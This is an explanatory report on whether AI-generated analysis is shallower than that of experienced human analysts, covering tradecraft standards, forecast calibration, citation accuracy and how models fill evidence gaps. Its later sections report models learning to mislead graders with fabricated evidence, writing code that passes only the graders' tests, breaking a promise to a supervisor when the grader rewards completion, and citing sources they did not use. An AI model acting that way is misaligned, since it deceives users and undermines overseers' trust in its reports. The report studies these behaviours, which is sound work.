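# Is AI-generated analysis shallower than it looks? Language models and experienced human analysts compared

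## What does it mean to say that an AI analysis looks deep but is shallow?

Analysis means gathering evidence on a question, weighing it and reaching a judgement someone can act on. People in intelligence, finance, law and policy research do it for a living, and since about 2025 computer programs have done it too, producing long reports in minutes. Critics say these reports have the structure, tone and citations of expert work without the evidence and testing that make expert work reliable. Others reply that this criticism applies more to older tools than to current ones.

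### Analysts, models and graders

Intelligence work is the clearest example of what an analyst is for. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they have others gather the information and interpret it. A stock analyst does something similar with company accounts, as does a lawyer advising on a merger with case law. In each case the customer has neither the time nor the access to redo the work, and so has to trust it. In this report, an experienced human analyst is someone with years of paid practice at this kind of work.

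A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, which enables it to summarise, translate, answer questions and draft. Its training knowledge is what it absorbed from that text, not the documents that a user supplies or the program retrieves for a particular task. A reader can check a sentence against those documents but not against training knowledge. A statement has grounding when the material that the writer received or cites supports it. Engineers use the term hallucination when a model produces a false statement or a non-existent source in the same fluent prose as everything else.

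A deep research system is a language model that plans searches, reads web pages and writes a long cited report. OpenAI released an early one, called Deep Research, in February 2025. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no person took part in writing it.

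A person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades text) then marks the report against a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements. An LLM judge is cheap and fast, but if it sees only the report, it is in the same position as a reader who does not open the sources.

### What evidential rigour requires

Evidential rigour is how far each judgement rests on identified, checked evidence, with gaps, assumptions and rival explanations stated. It differs from accuracy because a guess can turn out to be right, while a careful analyst can reach the wrong conclusion from good but incomplete evidence.

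The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a detailed written version of the idea in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as Intelligence Community Directive 203. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the Directive to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress passed a law in 2004 demanding proper analytic standards. The first version of the Directive followed in 2007. The current version requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. Analysis must also follow nine tradecraft standards, which cover the quality of sources, uncertainty, the separation of information from assumptions and judgements, alternatives, relevance to the customer, argument, changes from earlier judgements,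 accuracy, and visual material.

An analysis of an invented country, Norland, might include the sentence "Norland is stockpiling diesel because it plans to close its border in the spring." The sentence reads well enough, but it combines an observation, an explanation and a forecast, and gives the reader no way to tell how good any of them is.

The standard on sources requires the analyst to say where the report about the diesel came from and to describe anything that affects its quality, such as its age, the source's access and motives, and the chance of deception. The analyst would have to say, for example, whether the report rests on satellite photographs of full storage tanks or on the word of a fuel trader who profits when prices rise.

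"Plans to close" also gives no probability. The Directive defines terms for expressing one: "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and "very likely" 80 to 95%. The analyst also has to explain how much confidence the evidence and logic behind the judgement deserve. Confidence is separate from likelihood, because an analyst can judge an event likely on thin evidence, and analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

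The word "because" rests on an unstated assumption that Norland fills its tanks only when it expects to lose imports. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what happens to the judgement if it is false. McMahon illustrates the same discipline with a surveillance report. A team watches an espionage suspect drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. A report that says only "the suspect drove evasively" gives a characterisation and omits the facts a reader would need to dispute it.

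Norland may instead be stockpiling fuel for spring planting, or because it expects a price rise or fears that its neighbour will close the border first. The analyst has to assess the plausible alternatives and name indicators, which are observations that would make one of them more or less likely. McMahon would also have the writer explain why the evidence favours the main judgement over the alternatives.

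The standard on argument requires the analyst to acknowledge contrary information, such as a contract that Norland has just signed for rail deliveries across the border in May. Under the remaining standards, the analyst would add what a closure means for the customer and whether the previous report took the same view, with a chart of tank levels if it helps. The accuracy standard also says that analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to lower the risk of being wrong, so the analyst should replace "in the spring" with a date that someone can check.

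A version that meets the main requirements might run as follows:

> Satellite photographs from 3 February show that Norland's six state fuel depots are full, up from a third full a year earlier. Norland will likely close its border before the end of May. Confidence in this judgement is low because it relies on one official with second-hand access and assumes that Norland has no other reason to fill its depots. A contract for rail deliveries in May counts against a closure. The main alternative explanation is that Norland is storing fuel for spring planting. Deliveries of diesel to farms would support that explanation, but none has appeared so far.

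This is much better, but a writer could produce every phrase of it without the photographs, without the official, and without looking for any deliveries to farms. That possibility is the central difficulty in the dispute. The standards govern what a finished product should contain, so meeting them doesn't establish that the work behind it was done. A reader can establish that only by checking evidence outside the text.

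Grading has the same problem. ODNI has turned the standards into a scale for rating finished products, which van Gelder (2019) describes and questions in *The ODNI Rating Scale*. A grader who checks only whether the Norland passage mentions an alternative will award the point even if nobody looked for the deliveries, because finding that out requires opening the records. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit poses as an open research problem how to verify that a language model complies with the Directive when identical inputs can yield different outputs and the sources may be fabricated.

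### Three claims in one charge

The charge of shallowness, as people usually make it, runs together three claims:

1. The form of AI analysis outruns its evidence.
2. Experienced people do better on the same task.
3. Readers cannot see the difference.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Even if AI reports contain many statements that their sources don't support, people also write confident sentences on thin evidence. If they do it as often, AI analysis would be shallow but no worse than what customers already buy. Experienced analysts might produce better work because they are better at judging what matters, even if the model's citations are sound. And if every reader recognises a report as shallow, it wastes their time but doesn't mislead them. A badly supported report is dangerous when its reader acts on it anyway.

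Each question also needs a different test. A checker can find out whether a report looks better supported than it is by comparing its statements with its sources, without involving a human analyst. To find out whether people do better, researchers need a blind comparison, in which graders do not know whether a person or a model produced each piece, or they must wait for events to settle the question. Researchers must give readers work of known quality to find out how well they can judge it.

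### The critics

Most critics begin with the form of the analysis. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, the lawyer Yule Guttenbeil (2026) describes giving AI strong documents and asking it to attack them. Guttenbeil reports that almost every time, the tool invents weak points instead of finding them, and the critique turns out, when challenged, to be "a performance of rigour". If that is typical, having a model attack a shallow analysis may not improve it, because the attack can be just as shallow.

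The best-known examples are older and come from the first weeks of OpenAI's Deep Research. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked one row of a smartphone adoption table from OpenAI's own product page. The table put Japan at 69% iOS (Apple's system) and 31% Android, citing two data services, Statcounter and Statista. Evans found that Statcounter had not shown 69% for over a year. Statista's figures came from the research firm Kantar, whose numbers were nearly the reverse, 63% Android and 36% iOS. A Japanese regulator's survey gave about 53% Android and 47% iOS. The term "adoption" was also ambiguous. It could mean sales, phones in use or share of traffic, and Statcounter measures traffic, which overstates iPhones.

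Evans's conclusion was more about trust than average accuracy. Whether a table is 85% or 91% right, the user must check every number, so the tool saves no time. This argument may be too broad, since it would also apply to any table by a junior colleague with a known error rate. Evans still thought the tool could help an expert who could fix its mistakes, perhaps cutting a couple of days' work on a long report to a couple of hours.

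Adam Kucharski, who studies epidemics, gave the same product the harder job of collecting published measurements of antibody responses to one variant of the COVID-19 virus after vaccination and putting the raw values in a machine-readable table. In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, Kucharski found the table underwhelming, because a paper from Kucharski's own group the year before had hundreds of such measurements in its supporting data. The accompanying prose was passable as an overview of a few papers. Kucharski also wrote that no model had come near the work of the group's doctoral students, and that students improve, whereas a tool may always need close supervision. This view rests on one trial and a supervisor's experience, and like Evans's table, it is evidence about a product of early 2025.

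Another version of the charge, familiar in intelligence agencies, concerns the model's effect on the analyst. An analyst who asks a model for hypotheses at the start of a project lets its answer frame the question before any evidence is in. The framing sounds authoritative, the analyst builds on it under a deadline, and a reviewer sees a coherent argument without knowing how much of it anyone has thought through. Analysts who all rely on such tools may also converge on the same mainstream interpretation, although much of tradecraft is meant to preserve dissent. This is a hypothesis about how people behave, and it could be correct even if the model's output were usually good.

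*AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (King, 2025) takes its name from Michael Crichton's term for people's habit of spotting the errors in press coverage of their own field, then believing the rest of the news. King, who evaluates programmes professionally, easily corrects AI drafts on familiar topics, but accepted a chatbot's advice on flour for fish batter with no idea whether it was good. *Invisible Trust Markers* (McIntosh, 2026) describes the same weakness as trusting the wrapper instead of the contents, and retells a September 2026 CNN report about a US special operations analyst who asked a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship's manifest. Drawing on open reporting and classified intercepts, the chatbot stated with total confidence, but falsely, that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. Somebody caught the error before anyone acted, so the case illustrates the danger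 but doesn't show that readers are unable to catch such errors.

### The reply, and the case for dividing the work

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, thinks the newest models are often expert. In November, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using the term in the limited sense of a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The model still falls well behind people in some areas, but these gaps are harder to describe now that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain them.

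In one of Mollick's trials, a model rebuilt, as a website, a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, covering 35 major works. Separate AI agents compared its claims with the sources, and Mollick's own cross-checks, some of them with other AI systems, found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and when Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model produced confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them. These problems took minutes to fix, but the model had flagged none of them itself. Mollick treats them as matters of taste and judgement, though a critic could fairly say that the confident readings had the form of analysis without the evidence, since Auden's relevant comments existed and the model hadn't considered them.

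Other examples are more favourable to the models. In September, Mollick (2026) described in *The Overhang* how an earlier model, Fable 5.1, reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues. It placed some 5,000 books and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown, which is close to what Directive 203 requires of analysts. These examples are one enthusiast's demonstrations, with no human analyst doing the same task and no blind grading. They show that the newest models can work this way, but not how often they do.

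Mollick adds a condition to the claim that current models reliably do weeks of human work: "when properly guided and harnessed". This brings his position close to a third, that people and models should divide the work. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project of the American policy institute SCSP and its Australian counterpart ASPI, already had the phrase "human machine teaming" in its subtitle. McMahon would amend Directive 203 so that analysts who use AI must still rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, Defense One reported. In that last role, AI would be an LLM judge. Ellis also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents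 within a decade.

The members of this group disagree about which tasks to leave to people. Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, would let AI search, analyse data and comment on drafts but would leave the writing to people, partly because current AI prose is "vague and wrong in hard-to-notice ways" and partly because writing is a way of thinking. Ellis would let the model help with drafting but leave the thinking to people. If Grunewald is right that writing is a way of thinking, a tool that drafts key judgements is already doing some of the analyst's thinking.

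## How rigorous are experienced human analysts?

Calling AI analysis shallower than an expert's assumes that the expert's is deep. Researchers were testing that assumption long before language models could write a report. They compared experts' forecasts with what happened, tested the techniques that intelligence agencies teach, checked the references in published papers, and gave many people the same data to see whether they would agree.

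### Forecasts against events

Forecasts are the easiest part of an analyst's work to evaluate because they can be compared with what happened. A single miss proves little, since events given an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

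Suppose an analyst gives each of 20 events an 80% chance. If 16 of them happen, the analyst is perfectly calibrated. The analyst is overconfident if only 11 happen and underconfident if 19 do. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, so the calibrated analyst averages 0.16 and the overconfident one 0.31. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

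Besides being calibrated, a useful forecaster discriminates, giving higher probabilities to the events that go on to happen. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The political experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) beat undergraduates but did much worse than statistical models. They were overconfident, experience made no difference, and even the best of them explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Mandel and Barnes (2014), who summarise these results in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found much more accurate forecasts among Canadian government analysts. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94%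 of cases, explained 76% of the variation in outcomes and had an average Brier score of 0.074. The analysts tended to be underconfident, especially on hard or important questions, but they seldom gave probabilities near 50%.

These impressive figures leave out forecasts that nobody could score properly. About 16% had no number because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the rest were worded too loosely for a clear verdict. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back with middling values, the average score was still below 0.10.

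In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied that the two studies are hard to compare. Tetlock's experts were promised anonymity and often forecast five or more years ahead, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year and analysts had to defend them to managers. More than half of the Canadian forecasts were also nearly certain and correct, which may mean that the questions were easy. The coders rated difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could influence them. Mandel and Barnes tested this objection on a larger set of reports in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They found that the 2,013 forecasts they could code were again well calibrated and underconfident, and they found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the result. Even so, no common scale exists for comparing the difficulty of the Canadian questions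 with that of Tetlock's.

American results are more mixed. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) extracted 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports and found them poorly calibrated overall, too confident on some subjects and too cautious on others. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so other experienced analysts had to read them and assign probabilities, and may have introduced some of the error. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were overconfident at first but improved later.

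The worst figures come from people answering quickly and alone. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them at staff colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

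Friedman presents these as measurements of intuition, which is only a first step in real analysis. The Canadian forecasts, by contrast, had been discussed with colleagues and reviewed by a manager. That difference may explain much of the gap, although no study has tested the same people under both conditions. Overconfidence also occurs outside national security. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the scientists leading medical trials gave their own trials an average 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did.

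### Does the best-known technique help?

A structured analytic technique is a set procedure for testing a judgement. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which aims to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each of them, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. For Norland's full fuel depots, a small version would look like this:

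| Evidence | Norland will close its border | Norland is storing fuel for planting |
|---|---|---|
| All six depots are full | Consistent | Consistent |
| Norland has signed a contract for rail deliveries across the border in May | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| No diesel has reached the farms | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The full depots fit both explanations, so the analyst can drop that row even though it looked like the most striking evidence. The technique is at its best when it rules out evidence like this. But each explanation still has one mark against it, and the analyst must decide which mark is more damaging. The technique allows for grades such as "highly inconsistent" but doesn't explain how to assign them. It also gives no guidance on base rates, which here means how often Norland has closed its border before.

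*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested that technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them a half-day's training in it, then asked everyone which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and had 12 clues, such as the man's language, with the percentage of each tribe that fitted each clue. According to probability theory, the most likely tribe had a 46% chance of being his.

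Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose that tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have achieved 25%. Training made analysts more likely to consider which clues could separate the tribes, but only 12% of the trained group used the tribes' sizes, compared with 52% of the untrained group. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own working, and only five followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment therefore tests the technique as analysts use it after brief training, and doesn't show how well it would work if they followed it faithfully. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities from the same experiment and found that the trained group's judgments were less coherent and marginally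 less accurate.

These analysts averaged only 14 months in the job, so we can't infer much about veterans from their scores. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues review, compared people with and without analytic experience. The technique reduced confirmation bias in the inexperienced group but not in the experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants, so this is weak evidence. The version of the technique that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches had no significant effect on confirmation bias when tested.

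Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted such methods on the authority of respected insiders, relying on their common sense instead of systematic testing. Even the tradecraft standards are hard to apply consistently. Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters using the US standards gave unreliable marks and that a dependable assessment needs at least three raters, according to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. A finished matrix or a good mark from one reviewer is therefore weak evidence of rigour in a human report too.

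### Do the references support the text?

Long before language models invented sources, Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that the reference numbers in medical writing "may be no more than the trappings of credibility", and that the sources behind them might be misquoted, inapplicable or "occasionally even imaginary". *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, one of several reviews of what people find when they check references, opens with this warning.

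*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 studies covering some 32,000 cited claims. About 17% of the claims misreported their source. Major errors, where the source usually did not support the claim at all, made up 8% of all claims. In one minor error, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In one major error, an author supported a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, with sources that never mentioned the syndrome.

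The rate of quotation errors has not improved since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas put it at 25% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015) and later at 17%, but the drop comes from a change in counting. Some studies had reported how many references they checked but not how many claims rested on them. Once Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing figure, the older studies also came out at 17%. Results vary so widely that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

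At least in medical journals, human writers make a major citation error in about one cited claim in twelve. Some of those claims may still be true but have the wrong reference. The figure also leaves out claims that should have had a reference and didn't. It may not carry over to intelligence or financial reports, whose readers often cannot look up the sources.

### Same data, different answers

Two equally competent analysts can report every source correctly and still reach different conclusions. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the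 odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread.

Critics attribute some of the variation in the teams' results to the wording of the question. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and identified four different readings of what the teams had to estimate. Expertise may also have mattered more than the organisers thought. Another reanalysis found that the teams their peers had most confidence in got more similar results, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which applied the project's method to epidemiology.

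A much larger project, led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, makes it harder to blame analysts' disagreement on one badly worded question. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 457 analysts reanalysed data from 100 published studies, with at least five working independently on each. Only 34% of the reanalyses reproduced the original result within a narrow margin. On the broader conclusion, 74% agreed with the original, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Conclusions often diverge when hundreds of researchers reanalyze the same data* reports that experienced researchers with strong statistical backgrounds diverged as often as the others.

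Most of this disagreement probably arises because there are several defensible ways to handle the same data, not because analysts are careless. But a reader normally sees only one. A report that gives a single estimate without showing how much it depends on the writer's choices looks more certain than it is, whoever wrote it.

### What experience adds

The best evidence that years in the job improve judgement comes from the Canadian forecasts. Most of the senior analysts had more than four years in the unit. If one event happened and another didn't, seniors would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and juniors about 91%. Seniors were just as underconfident as juniors, though. Their advantage was real but modest, whereas Tetlock's experts gained nothing from experience.

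One reason may be that analysts learn little from experience without feedback. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. An analyst can therefore spend a career without learning how often the events they called "likely" happened. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* argues, based on other fields, that experts who review past cases without measuring accuracy often learn the wrong lessons.

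Defenders of experienced analysts usually point to other advantages: accountability, tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down), access to information, and skill at vetting sources. Accountability has the most evidence behind it. In psychology experiments, people who must justify their judgements think harder and are less overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the Canadian analysts' caution, but they did not test this. New recruits also answer to a manager, so accountability comes from the employer as much as from experience.

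There is also some evidence that subject knowledge helps. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a forecasting tournament with 743 participants, in which political knowledge predicted accuracy, as did cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in a team. But a well-read amateur can have that kind of knowledge. These studies did not measure whether analysts also have a feel for a country or an industry that improves their judgements beyond what they could write down.

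The value of access to classified information is just as uncertain. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a misconception that "superforecasters", the tournament's best amateurs, beat professional analysts with classified information by 30%. The comparison involved the tournament's best method of combining many people's forecasts, and this method accounted for part of the lead, so the result doesn't show how much the classified information helped.

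These studies hardly test how well analysts vet their sources. Silberzahn and colleagues gave every team the same data, and the reviews of medical references checked whether authors had reported a source correctly, not whether the source was reliable. In the tribe puzzle, Dhami and colleagues told the analysts that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so they could rely on everything he said. Experienced analysts may be far better than novices at recognising a lying informant, but none of these studies could have detected that difference.

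## How can a model produce the form of an analysis without the evidence?

A person who writes up evidence badly has usually read some of it. A language model can write the report whether or not it has read the evidence, because it learned the phrasing, the structure and many of the facts in training. A weekend project from June 2026 shows in detail how this can happen.

### A report that went beyond its sources

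Structured analytic techniques are slow because they need trained people working as a group. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) tried giving the work to a pipeline of AI agents with six roles, using a test question about Taiwan. Each agent was a language model with its own instructions and sometimes tools such as web search.

The agents split the question into sub-questions that overlapped. For Norland, this would be like asking both "Is Norland preparing to close its border?" and "What does Norland intend to do at its border?" The two searches would be largely the same, and neither would include diesel deliveries to farms.

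The pipeline then turned the sub-questions into collection tasks, which tell a collector what to find, but these were too broad to complete. A collector can complete a task such as "Find out whether any diesel has reached Norland's farms since February", or report that it can't be done. "Gather information on Norland's energy policy" has no clear point of completion, so a handful of web pages can pass for an answer. The agents retrieved little on Taiwan, yet the final report named actors who did not appear in the collected material.

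Those actors may well have been relevant, since a model's training data contain a great deal about Taiwan. But a reader would have been wrong to assume that the names came from the collection. Dimyanoglu answers the question in the post's full title with "Apparently Not". That conclusion is stronger than one question, a small model and untuned prompts can support, as Dimyanoglu's caveats make clear. The project is more useful for showing where evidence can be lost, and larger experiments have tested the likely causes separately.

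### Training knowledge fills the gaps

When a model writes a sentence, it draws on both the documents it was given and its training knowledge, and the sentence doesn't show which supplied the content. Adding a citation doesn't show this either. *Cited but Unused* (2026) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. A model can state a fact from memory and cite a passage that happens to agree with it. A reader who checks the source will find support for the claim and have no reason to suspect that the model didn't use it.

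An experimenter can tell the two apart by editing the passage. Suppose a retrieved article gives a company's founding year as 1998, and the model repeats the year and cites the article. The experimenter changes 1998 to 1993 throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and runs the question again. If the model now answers 1993, it used the article. If it still answers 1998, the year came from its training. The experimenter discards the case if the model gives neither year or both. The test requires a value to swap, so it works much better for names and dates than for the causal link in "Norland is stockpiling diesel because it plans to close its border".

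This matters even when the claim is correct, because training knowledge goes out of date and a citation makes an old fact look freshly checked. The Statcounter figure in Evans's smartphone table was more than a year old, which could be an error of this kind, though the figure could equally have come from an old web page.

Models can be more likely to guess when they have partial evidence than when they have none. *CLADE* (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a page that either didn't mention the answer or gave only the broad category it belonged to. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time when the page didn't mention the answer, but only 55.3% when it gave the category. For two other models of similar size, the rate fell by 27 and 32 points. In one example, all five models tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia, some with complete confidence. The answer options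 probably encouraged guessing. When the models had to write their own answers, none named the exact answer from a page that gave only the category, and in 17.5 to 45% of cases they gave the category, which was all the page supported. The multiple-choice result is still a concern for analysis, where evidence is nearly always partial.

Larger models have a related problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models do well on questions they can solve but rarely decline to answer those that lack necessary information. A model may even notice that information is missing but keep reasoning and give a definite answer.

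However, leading models readily defer to evidence that contradicts their training when it is coherent and convincing. A 2021 experiment swapped names in passages and found that models tended to stick with what they had learned in training, but according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), later work traced this result to the crudeness of the swaps. Training knowledge is therefore probably most dangerous where retrieval finds little, as it did for Taiwan. Crude editing could also make the 1998 test overstate the role of memory, which is a good reason to change the titles too.

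Some models also try web addresses from memory rather than from search results. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, tracked the web pages that each model tried to open. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% were on sites that had not come up in its searches, compared with less than 5% for most other systems. This is partly a strength, since an experienced financial analyst would also go straight to the US securities regulator's website. But the remembered addresses failed more often, sometimes because the model had invented them. Unlike a bad address, a wrong fact recalled from memory goes into the report without triggering an error message.

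### Instructions are requests

Telling the model to use only the supplied sources helps, but the instruction is just more text for the model to take into account. Unlike a web form that rejects phone numbers containing letters, a prompt can't block a sentence that breaks its rules.

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models followed such an instruction on 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by large US companies. Each model gave two scores between −1 (pessimistic about the company) and +1 (optimistic). One score could reflect the investor's outlook, but the other had to be a neutral reading of the evidence, whatever role the prompt assigned.

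The roles moved the neutral score anyway. The average shift was 0.20 across four of them, including a short seller (who profits when a share price falls) and a risk manager. It ranged from 0.02 for one of Google's Gemma models to 0.40 for a small Llama model from Meta. When Asaad and colleagues gave every role exactly the same passages from the filing, 69% of the shift remained. Most of it therefore came from how the models interpreted the evidence, rather than from different roles searching for different passages.

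The shift was smaller when the prompt kept the model neutral and described the user as the cautious investor. For the short seller's outlook, the typical reduction was 73%. The experiment doesn't show which score was right, because the neutral reading was only a reference point. It also included no human analysts, and a human short seller may well read a filing gloomily too.

Instructions to abstain have a similar limit. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes Setiawan's test of small models, in which these instructions worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Intelligence analysts routinely deal with misleading evidence, which is why Directive 203 covers deception.

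### Training can reward what persuades

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings. Graders mark its answers, a second model learns to predict the marks, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted marks. If the graders miss an unsupported claim, training won't make such claims less likely, and if they like how it sounds, training will make similar claims more likely.

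Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) One model answered questions about passages of several thousand words and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

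Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely improved. Wrong answers also became harder to catch. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues had noticed that graders relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the graders' tests.

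The models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and the graders were in a hurry. The experiment shows that ordinary training on human approval can produce persuasive errors, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in current products.

More recent evidence concerns reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do the job properly whenever the grader rewards doing so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3, taken from partway through its training, on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards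 finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. Neither version had received safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that people used, and the tasks involved code, not reports. But the same process could easily affect analysis. If a rubric awards a point for mentioning an alternative explanation, a reward-seeking model gains the point by mentioning one and gains nothing more by investigating it.

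Rewarding correct answers instead of approval may not solve this problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with the models they came from, on four sets of questions. It measured how often they cited passages that they had not drawn their claims from. The training rewarded correct answers regardless of where they came from, and it made no detectable difference in eleven of the twelve comparisons. In the other, the agent got 3 points worse.

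### Evidence disappears between steps

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a deep research system that divides the work on a report among several software agents. The agent that writes the report works from a plan, one-page notes by research agents and a numbered list of web addresses. According to the guidelines for the people who check the report's sentences, some sentences may draw on the titles in that list. The writing agent has to omit whatever the notes leave out or supply it from training knowledge.

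In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a step can distort a judgment. They took managers' discussions of results from 300 quarterly filings by large US companies, along with 297 transcripts of calls with investors. Two models read each document in full and judged whether it was bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly, sell, hold or buy). Another model then summarized each document to about 4% of its length, and the first two models judged the summaries instead.

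Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had the judges reread the full documents. The table gives the share of documents on which the judgement changed.

| What the judging models read the second time | Filings | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
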